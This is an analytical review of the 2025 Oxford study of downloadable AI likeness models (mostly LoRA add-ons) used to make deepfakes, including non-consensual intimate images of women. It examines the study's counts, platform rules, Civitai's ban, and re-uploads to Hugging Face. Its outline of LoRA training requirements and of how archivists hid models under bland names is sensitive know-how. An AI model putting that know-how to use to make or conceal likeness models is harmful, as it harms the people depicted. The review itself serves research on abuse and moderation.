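# "Deepfakes on Demand": the 2025 Oxford study of downloadable AI models that imitate real people

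## What the study counted: small add-ons that teach an image model one person's face

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable AI model files built to produce pictures of identifiable real people. Users had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since November 2022. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the files depicted women.

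All three authors belong to the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet's effects on society. Hawkins, a doctoral student there, led the work. They released a preprint in May 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version in June in the proceedings of FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Citations vary because the preprint lists the authors as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, while the published version lists them as Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell. The main figures are the same in both versions.

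The Wellcome Trust, the Sloan Foundation, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care, the research council EPSRC and the Luminate Group funded Mittelstadt's and Russell's part. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during the research. The institute's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), says that Google neither funded the research nor contributed to it. Hawkins's job is still relevant because Google makes image models that it keeps on its own servers, and the study is about the rival, downloadable kind. Hawkins is also among the many contributors listed in Google's paper on Imagen 3, one of its server-hosted models. The study cites that paper for the point that such models make abusive images harder to produce. The count doesn't depend on Google, because it uses metadata (the name,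 tags, description, upload date and download count attached to an uploaded model) that anyone could fetch at the time, and the researchers published the code they used to fetch it.

### Open models, and why a filter does not stay on them

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Most of the well-known ones work by diffusion. During training, a program adds noise to existing pictures, and the model learns to remove it with the help of a text description. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights.

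With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private. Users send their descriptions to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a description or check a picture before sending it back. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open, and users can run it on their own computers and alter it as they like.

A filter is usually a separate program that sits between the model and the user, and it works as long as someone else controls the machine. The technology news site 404 Media reported that OctoML, a company whose servers produced images for visitors to the model-sharing site Civitai, switched on a filter for everything its service generated. Blocked requests began to return an error message, and a Civitai community manager warned users that the filter would probably stop harmless pictures too. OctoML could do this in an evening because the pictures were generated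 on its own servers. It could not do the same for people who had downloaded a model from Civitai and were running it at home, because they could leave the filter out. A developer can also keep sexual pictures out of the training data, which makes the model itself worse at producing them, but Hawkins and colleagues doubt how much this achieves when users can easily train the model further.

Two families of open models matter for the study, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, and it became the foundation of most hobbyist image-making. Flux followed in August 2024 from Black Forest Labs, a company that VentureBeat said was started by Stable Diffusion's creators. Whether a model is "open" or "closed" depends more on how the company decides to release it than on the technology. Black Forest Labs kept the "pro" version of Flux behind a paid connection but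 let people download the weights of the other two versions (Black Forest Labs, 2024). All three versions have 12 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

People share altered versions of these models on hosting platforms. Hugging Face hosts models for all kinds of tasks. At the time of the study it had more than 1.2 million, over 50,000 of them for making images. Civitai, which launched in November 2022, specialises in images and works more like a social network. Its users can follow one another, post the pictures they make, tip the people whose models they like, and generate pictures on the site without downloading anything.

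The harm at issue in "Deepfakes on Demand" is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The term "deepfake" is broader and covers any synthetic picture of an identifiable person that looks authentic. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a satirical deepfake of a politician may be innocuous, while one that shows a celebrity naked is not. "Deepfakes on Demand" counts deepfake model variants, which are models or add-ons that someone has adapted to depict an identifiable real person, whatever the pictures are for.

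### How a small file can carry a face

Fine-tuning adapts a general base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Full fine-tuning is clumsy because it may change every number in the model and produces a second model as large as the first.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, though they note that the principle applies to the same kind of layer in any neural network. Such a layer takes in a list of *k* numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns to give *d* numbers out. Full fine-tuning can alter all *dk* entries of *W*. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change needed for one narrow purpose is far simpler than *W* itself, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices: *B*, with *d* rows and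 *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The layer then computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

and *W* stays frozen throughout. Training touches only *B* and *A*, which have *r*(*d* + *k*) entries between them. *B* starts out as all zeros, so at first the add-on does nothing, and the output moves away from that of the base model only as training proceeds.

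Suppose, for illustration, that *d* and *k* are both 3,072 and *r* is 16. *W* then has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 entries. *B* and *A* together have 16 × 6,144 = 98,304, or about 1% as many. However long the training goes on, the change can push the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. The base model already has general knowledge of the visual world, which would be hard to teach under that limit. The number of people who use the method for likenesses suggests that the limit still leaves enough room to learn one face.

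LoRA reduces the size of the files people store and send far more than it reduces the memory needed for training. When Hu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, a factor of 10,000. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, a factor of between three and four, because the frozen base model still has to be in memory while the add-on trains. A hundred add-ons plus one shared copy of GPT-3 take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

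Sites like Civitai depend on users being able to download a base model once and then swap add-ons in and out. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 94% of the items published on Civitai up to January 2025 were add-ons, and only about 4% were models that could produce a picture unaided. In the Oxford study, 80% of the variants were tagged as LoRA, a type of add-on. The phrase "Deepfake image generators" in the press release's title is therefore a bit loose, because most of the files generate nothing until someone loads them into a base model.

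Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, observed that Civitai hosted likenesses of real people alongside models made for pornography, and that users could easily combine the two. A likeness file made entirely from ordinary photographs, with no sexual label, can therefore still supply the face in NCII, though it can also be used to make non-sexual pictures.

The study's account of the history needs some correction. Hawkins and colleagues write that few open models were widely fine-tuned before 2024, and they credit newer designs, including the one behind Flux, with opening the way to LoRA. But Wei and colleagues collected the metadata of every model on Civitai in December 2023, eight months before Flux came out, and found that 84.4% of the 87,042 models were LoRA files or a close relative. Flux may well have made the likenesses better, but the practice of making them with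 small add-ons was already well established.

### Twenty images, 24 GB and 15 minutes

The most quoted claim about how easy it has become to make a new variant is that it takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from what other people had written or filmed, and did not test them. They trained no models, and for ethical reasons they generated no images with other people's models. Many uploaders state in their descriptions that they used about 20 pictures, and the writer of a guide on Civitai recommends 20 to 30 for a Flux add-on. The time and memory figures come from online tutorials, particularly a YouTube video whose maker advertises both.

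People who publish tutorials have some reason to quote their best case. Each figure is a minimum from a different source, so the paper has no evidence that using all the minimums together would produce a convincing likeness. The uploaders of some of the most popular variants cite around 200 pictures, which suggests that quality takes more than the minimum number.

The hardware claim is the weakest part of the paper's account. "Deepfakes on Demand" concludes that a "consumer-grade laptop" is enough, but the 24 GB of graphics memory it cites is more than most laptops have and is typical of an expensive desktop graphics card. Even 24 GB is tight for Flux, whose 12 billion parameters take up that much memory at two bytes each before training begins, so the figure must already assume some further memory saving.

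The claim can fairly be read as a plausible lower bound for a hobbyist with a good desktop machine, but there is little evidence that it reflects the typical effort. Many private people have more than twenty photographs on a public social media account, and that extends the risk beyond celebrities much more than the 15 minutes does. Some people don't need the machine, because they can have a model made for them or download a finished variant without doing any training. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a later survey of image models made for purposes that hosting platforms prohibit or restrict, traced one group of 668 such models to a service that builds them to order and had completed 914 commissions. These covered more than likenesses of real people.

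### A variant, a download and an image

Hawkins and colleagues have figures for variants, which are files on a hosting platform, and for downloads, each of which is one transfer of a file to somebody's computer. They have no figures for the images people make with those files, and a person may use a downloaded file a thousand times or never. They write that the platforms offer no way to get statistics on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because people make the images on private machines.

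The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many pictures people make, and can be too high or too low. Some people download a file and never open it, or download it again when they change computers. Others use a model on Civitai's own site, where they can make pictures without downloading it. Wei and colleagues, who had data on both models and posted pictures, found that 17% of the models on Civitai had tags with a sexual theme, compared with 72% of the pictures. Part of that gap arose because software labelled many of the pictures and counted things like "sexy attire". But a model's tags are also weak evidence of how people use it, since 37% of the sexual pictures came from models without any sexual tag and were sexual because of what the user typed.

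Much of the coverage lost this distinction. SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, from a British online-safety charity, describes all 35,000 variants as models for synthetic sexual content and treats the 15 million downloads as a measure of abuse. Cherwell's *University calls for tighter measures* (2025), in the Oxford student newspaper, goes straight from downloads to a rapid increase in harmful output, and ASIS International's *Researchers*, written for security professionals, describes the downloads as "fueling" that increase. Hawkins and colleagues had themselves made this inference in the press release, where they wrote that the data "point towards a rapid increase" in AI-generated NCII. There may well have been an increase, since the paper cites a report by the company ActiveFence that sexually explicit deepfake images rose by 87% from 2022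 to 2023, but that figure comes from someone else's count of images and covers a period before Flux existed. The Oxford data show that the means of making such images became easier to get, which is a reason to expect more of them but doesn't measure how many were made.

"Deepfakes on Demand" set out to measure the tools used to make deepfakes. Earlier work on NCII had mostly studied the images, such as how many circulated, how many teenagers had come across them, and how many visits a deepfake pornography site received. Hawkins and colleagues argue that there was "little literature studying the root cause", by which they mean the models and the sites that host them. "Little" is fair, but the paper doesn't cite the two closest works. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale described the hosting of real people's likenesses on Civitai. In 2024, Wei and colleagues classed 20,490 of Civitai's models as deepfakes,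 though their loose definition included tags such as "realism". "Deepfakes on Demand" added another year of uploads, a comparison with Hugging Face, and a close look at Flux, which had been out for only a few months when the team collected its data.

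## How the models were counted and how far the numbers reach

Hawkins and colleagues made two counts, which people often quote as one. The total of almost 35,000 comes from searching Civitai for a single tag, while the finding that 96% of the variants depict women comes from a smaller set of models that the researchers labelled by hand.

### Every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity"

People who upload a model to Civitai can tag it, and "Celebrity" is one of the most useful tags for finding likenesses. The researchers fetched the metadata of every model with that tag, up to December 2024, and treated each one as a deepfake model variant. They found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 433 each. Of these models, 27,549 (80%) were tagged as LoRA.

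"Deepfakes on Demand" generously rounds its count of 34,439 models to "almost 35,000." Its totals also contain two minor inconsistencies. An appendix gives 34,440 models, and the introduction gives "more than 15 million" downloads, although the total in the table is just under 15 million.

The search relies on a tag that uploaders apply themselves, so it includes mislabelled models and misses any likeness whose uploader didn't use the tag. After an initial look, the researchers concluded that "Celebrity" models were almost all meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, but they give no sample size or error rate.

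The best check comes from a 2026 paper by Wagner and Cetinic in *Big Data & Society*. They collected the metadata of 231,252 Civitai models in January 2025 and used a different marker, a "person of interest" flag. They found it on 33,804 add-ons, which is 15.3% of all add-ons on the site and within 2% of the Oxford total. The two labels may not pick out the same models, and if each misses some that the other catches, the true number is higher than both counts. Still, the counts would be unlikely to be this close if the Oxford study's tag were badly unreliable.

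A later count came out far lower.

| Count | How it found models of real people | Data up to | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai's "Celebrity" tag | December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai's "person of interest" flag, add-ons only | January 2025 | 33,804 |
| Wang and colleagues | Keyword search of eight hosting platforms | May 2026 | 935 |

The count in the last row is much lower mostly because the method was different. Wang and colleagues searched the platforms for 99 keywords, only ten of which were for likenesses of real people. They then kept a model only if a language model gave the highest possible confidence score that the uploader was advertising a prohibited or restricted use. They also searched a year after Civitai banned models of real people, but the difference between 34,439 and 935 is a poor measure of the ban's effect.

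These figures don't show how many people were depicted, since several variants can depict the same person. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the subject of each likeness, discarded the doubtful cases, merged the repeats and counted 8,243 individuals. That count is probably too low, because a language model can only identify someone with a public record.

The Oxford count has the same problem with private people. Hawkins and colleagues report that 1,165 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, 504 a YouTube tag, 317 a Twitch tag and 287 a TikTok tag. They looked into some of the subjects and found that not all could be called celebrities. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The paper doesn't estimate how many of the subjects are lesser-known people. "Celebrity" is also a poor search term for finding them, because someone who makes a model of a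 classmate or a former partner has little reason to use that tag or to upload the file publicly.

A fairly small group supplies most of the variants. The 2,804 uploaders averaged about 12 each, but 1,397 uploaded only one and a single account uploaded 975. The more active half therefore supplied about 96% of the total. Tips are very unlikely to be their motive, since tips on all the variants totaled about 1.5 million Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, worth roughly $1,500, or four cents a variant.

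Downloads are spread widely across the variants. The 100 most downloaded drew 1,432,393 downloads, about 9.6% of the total, while the other 34,339 averaged about 390 each. Of the top 100, 97 depict a woman, one depicts a man and two depict mixed groups. Film and television account for 46 of the 100, music for 25, adult entertainment for 14 and internet personalities for 13.

### The growth curve

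The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. In December 2024 users uploaded almost 2,400 of these models, compared with an average of about 1,325 a month over the whole period.

The curve probably exaggerates the growth because it comes from one snapshot, which includes only the models still on Civitai when the researchers collected their data. Uploaders sometimes delete files, and people can ask Civitai to take down models of them. Models from early 2023 had been exposed to removal for almost two years, compared with only a few weeks for those from December 2024. The missing models are therefore probably mostly old ones, which would make the true curve flatter. The paper does not discuss this, and measuring the difference would require matching the data against an earlier snapshot.

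Civitai as a whole was also growing, from the roughly 87,000 models that Wei and colleagues found in December 2023 to more than 231,000 thirteen months later. Some of the increase in models imitating real people is due to this overall growth.

Flux's release fits the timing of the jump, but Hawkins and colleagues don't break the "Celebrity" models down by base model. Their second count found 1,085 Flux likenesses on Civitai from the five months after Flux's release. That is a lot for a new model, but well below the number of "Celebrity" uploads in December alone. The second count's filters also left out many Flux models, so comparing the two counts can't show how much of the jump was due to Flux.

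### 15,349 models labelled by hand

For the second count, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for text-to-image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They dropped models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, along with the developers' own base models and compressed copies of them. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. This left 15,349 models.

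They then judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person, and looked up personal names on Google. They counted a model named after a film character if its sample pictures were meant to look realistic, but not if it made only cartoon versions.

| Deepfake model variants | Stable Diffusion | Flux | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 197 of 5,158 (3.8%) |
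| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11.2%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35.3%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18.5%) |
| Both | 810 of 10,991 (7.4%) | 1,271 of 4,358 (29.2%) | 2,081 of 15,349 (13.6%) |

The paper gives a total of 2,083 variants, 2,008 of them (96.4%) depicting women, but its table rows add up to 2,081 and 2,006, which gives the same percentage. The remaining variants depict 74 men and one person who identifies as non-binary. On Civitai, the variants depicting women accounted for 98.4% of the downloads. The paper also gives 7.3% for Stable Diffusion, but 810 of 10,991 is closer to 7.4%.

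The 96% figure comes from a hand-labelled set that is not a random sample. It strictly describes only models with at least 250 downloads whose titles name the base model. These criteria evidently exclude most models, since Civitai had 27,549 "Celebrity" models tagged as LoRA and the second count found only 1,884 likenesses there. It is still reasonable to expect a similar figure for the rest, because the top 100 models and the tags on the "Celebrity" models show a similar pattern. Of the "Celebrity" models, 6,883 are tagged "female" and 99 "male", though most have neither tag.

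The gap between Flux and Stable Diffusion is harder to interpret. People who adapted Flux appear four times as likely to have made a likeness, but naming habits could account for some of the difference. Stable Diffusion was the default in 2023, so uploaders had little need to mention it, while those with a Flux version had good reason to name it. A search by name would then find a larger share of the Flux likenesses. Hawkins and colleagues also found that the share of likenesses among new Flux LoRAs on Civitai rose steadily, to 44.3% in December 2024. The site's growth can't inflate a share. But if this chart uses the same 250-download minimum, the latest month includes only models that reached it within weeks, and likenesses may well do that faster than other models.

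The comparison between platforms is even weaker. The study counted a Hugging Face model if it had at least 10 downloads in the past month, but a Civitai model if it had at least 250 in total, even if none were recent. Hugging Face's set also includes full models, while Civitai's has only add-ons.

The download counts for the two platforms cover different periods. The 197 variants on Hugging Face had 77,912 downloads in one month, while the 1,884 on Civitai had about 1.48 million since they were uploaded. At that monthly rate, Hugging Face would match Civitai's lifetime total in 19 months, with about a tenth as many variants. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the monthly figures may understate Hugging Face's downloads.

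The researchers also compared names across the two platforms and found 716 possible duplicates, which they kept so that they could measure popularity on each platform. They don't report how many of the 716 are likenesses. Even if every likeness on Hugging Face had one duplicate on Civitai, there would still be 1,884 distinct variants.

The paper does not report how many people labelled the models or how often labellers agreed. Wang and colleagues had two people independently label samples of their data, and they agreed on 93.65% of the decisions about what a model was for. Agreement in the Oxford study would probably have been high for well-known names. Private people are harder to label because a Google search may not find anyone by that name, and the labeller then has to decide whether the person exists.

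### How much of it is sexual?

According to the paper's abstract, many of the variants show signs of being intended to generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The evidence comes from their metadata. Among the "Celebrity" models, 4,998 (14.5%) have the tag "sexy" and 2,975 (8.6%) have "pornstar". More direct tags are rare: "porn" appears on 221, "breasts" on 85, "nude" on 77 and "nsfw" (not safe for work) on 46. In the text, Hawkins and colleagues give the share for "nude" as 0.13%, but that is the share for "nsfw".

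One model can have several of these tags, and the paper does not report the overlaps, so adding the percentages could count some models more than once. Together, the "sexy" and "pornstar" tags cover between 14.5% of the models, if every "pornstar" model is also tagged "sexy", and 23%, if none is. The rarer tags would add little.

The two common tags, "sexy" and "pornstar", are both ambiguous. "Sexy" is popular across Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all models tagged "woman", compared with 1.3% of add-ons tagged "man". By that standard the likenesses are, if anything, less openly sexualised than the site's other models of women. "Pornstar" describes the subject's job and is not direct evidence of what the uploader put into the model. Many people who download such a model probably do want sexual pictures, and a performer's agreement to make a film is not consent to those pictures.

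The descriptions are also hard to interpret. "Porn" appears 765 times in them and "sex" 722 times, but some of the uploaders who used these words were telling people not to make pornography.

The second count has a similar problem, because it is largely a count of adult performers. The researchers classed a model as sexual if its title contained one of seven words, such as "nsfw" or "xxx", or if it was a likeness of someone who appears in adult material. By this definition, 257 of the deepfake variants (about 12%) were also sexual. None of the 130 Flux models among them had an openly explicit term in its title, though many had a hint such as "(18+)". They were included because the women they depict appear in adult material.

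Hawkins and colleagues can fairly reply that Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so an uploader with that purpose had good reason to hide it. Gorwa and Veale had pointed out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that users could hide their intent in how they trained a model. More recent evidence supports the worry about relying on metadata. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image add-ons on a large hosting platform as part of the UK AI Security Institute's work on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Only 21% came with a detailed training record, and uploaders control what the descriptions contain. Among these 21%, just 22 add-ons showed a full pattern associated with deliberately hidden abilities, but a careful uploader would presumably not leave such a record.

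The problem with the reply is that an uploader who hides a sexual purpose can leave the same metadata as one who has none. Better evidence would have to come from the model files. Wagner and Cetinic gathered some by reading the training captions stored inside many of Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from a sexual category. They don't give a separate figure for models of real people, which would help more here.

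Hawkins and colleagues chose not to run the models because each test would have added to the supply of non-consensual deepfakes. That choice was defensible, but it leaves them without evidence on how many variants can produce nudity or how good the likenesses are. They do report that many sample pictures were almost indistinguishable from photographs, though uploaders choose those samples.

The metadata support a narrower claim than the abstract makes. A substantial minority of the variants have some sexual reference in their metadata, often only the subject's profession, and the purpose of the rest is unknown.

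### Paid requests for likenesses

Civitai's "bounties" provide evidence about demand. A user offers Buzz for a model or picture, and other users compete to supply it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 (6.7%) were for the likeness of a real person.

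A language model picked out the candidates, and one person checked them all. For requests that Civitai had rated as adult, the model received only the text, because it rejected the most explicit images. It was therefore more likely to miss candidates in that group. Ghosh and colleagues used a single checker to limit exposure to graphic material, and they list this among the study's weaknesses.

Women were the subject of 289 of the 323 requests (89%) and men of 31. The Oxford figure is even more skewed towards women. Four requesters said they wanted a model of themselves or their spouse. Nobody could verify this, but it suggests that a few likenesses may be consensual. Hawkins and colleagues infer a lack of consent because no description they examined mentioned consent. That inference is safer for film stars than for people who make a living from their own image online.

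Only 24 of the 323 requests (7%) were openly for adult content, compared with 48% of all bounties. Explicit labels are similarly scarce among the Oxford tags. In both cases, this could mean that many people wanted non-sexual pictures, or that they avoided asking for sexual ones in public.

The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake requests, slightly more than the equivalent share for other bounties. Ghosh and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.45 for deepfake requests, on a scale where 0 means everyone posts equally and a value close to 1 means one person posts nearly everything. The Oxford figures imply a coefficient of at least 0.47 for uploaders, so supply is at least as concentrated as demand. Bounties also pay far more than tips. The average bounty was $5.30 for ordinary requests and $6.00 for adult ones, and either amount is more than the combined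 tips of a hundred typical "Celebrity" variants.

Civitai had a notice for requests involving a real person. It reminded users that only non-sexual, non-commercial images were allowed, and it told the person depicted how to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the ordinary deepfake requests but on only 58.3% of the adult ones, where it mattered most. The second percentage is rough because there were only 24 adult requests, 10 of which lacked the notice.

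## What the platforms prohibited, what they removed and where the models went

In late 2024 Hugging Face and Civitai both banned sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, but they differed on whether users could upload a model of somebody's face. Hawkins and colleagues read both sets of rules to see whether the platforms allowed the model variants counted in the study.

### Rules about pictures and rules about models

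One clause of Hugging Face's content policy prohibited sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people in it. A second prohibited any content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", sexual or not. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that every likeness on Hugging Face probably broke the second clause, because no model page they examined mentioned consent. They thought many broke the first clause too, but their evidence for that is thin, consisting of suggestive usernames and captions that describe the person in a sample picture as beautiful and fit.

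A 404 Media reporter read the policy differently and found nothing in it that explicitly forbids models of real people (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, July 2025). The reporter may have read a different version, since the Oxford paper cites one from 2023 and the article words the rule on sexual content slightly differently. If Hugging Face dropped the broader clause in between, a non-sexual likeness that broke the rules in 2024 may have been acceptable a year later. An earlier case supports the stricter reading. 404 Media reported that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated a head of state singing, and that the co-founder said impersonating someone without consent was against the company's terms. Similar models of another head of state stayed up.

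Civitai prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context" and gave examples of unacceptable clothing, poses and body parts. But these rules applied to the pictures on the site. A LoRA of an actress was acceptable as long as its sample pictures showed her dressed, even though anyone could download it and make nude pictures of her. One uploader wrote that the training pictures were explicit and that the output would tend to be explicit too.

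Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, but their paper contradicts itself on whether the variants broke the rules. In the abstract, they write that the variants violate the platforms' terms of service. In the detailed discussion, they conclude that many of Civitai's variants went against the intent of its rules but not the wording. The discussion is more relevant to the headline count, which covers only Civitai, and it suggests that Civitai allowed most of the variants counted.

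Civitai was much stricter about children. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors and had signed safety principles from Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce photorealistic minors. They took this as a sign that takedowns can work when a platform looks for violations.

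That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The figures are Civitai's own, and the study examined only metadata, which someone making such a model has reason to falsify. Still, Civitai could evidently apply a rule to model files as well as pictures, and before 2025 it had not done so for models of adults.

### Why Civitai banned models of real people

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Hawkins and colleagues released their study on 7 May. About two weeks later, Civitai told users that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which they could not buy Buzz or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn,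 Cut Off*.

Civitai's ban came the same week. Its announcement is dated 22 May, while 404 Media gives the date as 23 May. The ban covered all models and images of real people, whether or not the person was famous or the content was sexual. It also covered fan art of film characters if the picture was based on the actor.

Civitai's immediate reason for the removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article for 404 Media (Maiberg, 2025). The removal was to be finished within the week. Civitai also named two laws, the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed.

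The payment partners explain the timing best. The AI Act had been law since the previous year, and Civitai started restricting likenesses in April, before Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The laws may have mattered indirectly, by making payment companies more nervous about sites like Civitai.

404 Media also lists its own reporting among the sources of pressure. It had been reporting since 2023 on people who used Civitai's likeness models to make NCII, and a payment company could well have noticed. But Civitai didn't name the processor that cut it off, so the reporting's influence is hard to check.

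In a note added to its press release on 27 May, the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the ban and claimed only that the decision "aligns directly" with the study's recommendations. The April restrictions came first, so the study can't have started the process, though it may have added to the pressure.

"Aligns directly" also slightly overstates the match between Civitai's removals and the study's recommendations. Hawkins and colleagues had advised platforms to enforce their rules more consistently, consider banning the small group of users who upload most of the variants, and ask for evidence of consent before hosting a likeness. Civitai removed likenesses whether or not the person had agreed, though it said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let some models return.

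The commercial incentive seems to have worked as the payment companies intended. Civitai later regained card payments, through the processor Stripe, for a service called Civitai Green, and credited its moderation for this.

### What survived the ban

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its policy, according to figures from Wagner and Cetinic that 404 Media reported. That is well above the Oxford count, and growth accounts for much of the difference. If users kept uploading "Celebrity" models at the December 2024 rate of almost 2,400 a month, the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May. The rest could be due to faster growth or to untagged models, which the Oxford search would have missed.

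The ban removed a very large number of files from the site where most people had found them, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

Users also had some warning. They began organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when it became clear that payment companies were forcing changes, and worked faster after the ban. Civitai had promised a short period of access, but only to the models' uploaders. When Maiberg searched the site for the article of 27 May, many models had already gone, and one archivist complained that "many thousands" could no longer be saved. In a Telegram channel devoted to AI-generated NCII, one prolific maker of such images said the removals had really affected them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that fast removal does more good than slow removal.

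In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Its reporter checked the archivists' index against a list from Wagner and Cetinic of the models Civitai had removed, which included a digital fingerprint for each file. The fingerprints make this count more reliable than one based on names, because they link each copy to a known likeness model. The count is a minimum because it includes only copies the archivists had indexed. At least one in ten of the 50,000 deleted models was available again on a single platform within two months. It is not known how many of the most popular models were among them.

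The archivists had given the copies bland names such as "Test model", so nobody could tell from the Hugging Face page that they depicted anyone. For the Oxford study, Hawkins and colleagues had relied on names and descriptions to find their 197 likenesses on Hugging Face. The same search in July 2025 would have missed most of the copies, and could have found almost as few likenesses as before.

Other files were openly labelled. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published by the AI news site Transformer in July 2025, describes dozens of models with explicit filenames, built to make pornographic pictures of female celebrities. At least one was intended for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. That model had been up for almost five months, so it was on Hugging Face before Civitai's ban, although most of the material seems to have come from the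 archiving effort. These files broke Hugging Face's rule on sexual content under any reading, and a moderator could have recognised them from their filenames.

Hugging Face's head of communications told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content" that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself. Transformer sent a list of links, and by 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models. It had not banned the users who had uploaded most of them.

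Little had changed a year later. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen LoRAs intended for making nude pictures of people in and around politics. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, as were some or all of the earlier uploaders' files, but most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts.

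The two investigations show that Hugging Face left plainly labelled files up for months and responded only partially even when a journalist sent it a list of links. Neither investigation was a systematic count, so they can't show what share of such models Hugging Face finds and deletes by itself.

Many of Civitai's users and model makers moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site for sharing models and making pictures, 404 Media reported. But in July 2025 Tensor.Art announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies probably have less influence over Hugging Face, because it serves universities and large companies and likeness models are a tiny part of what it hosts.

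Civitai's own clean-up was also incomplete. In February 2026 Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported, citing MIT Technology Review, that deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available on Civitai. Some of the responses are probably model files, since 86% of the deepfake requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected before the ban involved LoRAs. It isn't clear how many remained, or whether anyone had posted new ones since the ban. Models of private people are probably the hardest for Civitai to find because, as Maiberg pointed out, automated systems can't recognise them.

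### Editing tools that need only one photograph

By 2026 people could easily make NCII without a deepfake model variant. An image-editing model alters a picture according to a written instruction, so someone with one photograph of a classmate can ask it to undress her without having to collect twenty pictures, train a LoRA or find one that somebody else has made. Hugging Face hosts many image-editing models in Spaces, web pages that run a model in the browser with nothing to install. It had 1.5 million Spaces of all kinds in July 2026.

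Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined these tools for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They first looked for safeguards by collecting the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and having a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% of those checked their output, and none checked the user's instruction or the picture the user supplied.

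The test covered only code written by the Spaces' developers, so it could miss a filter inside an outside service that a Space relies on. The language model may also have misread some of the code. Such errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

A missing filter matters less if the model can't produce nudity, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one a picture of a woman and told it to make her topless, using an AI-generated woman so that the test harmed no real person. Seven models complied. The test was small, with only one picture and one instruction, but the request was easy to refuse because the researchers did nothing to disguise it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

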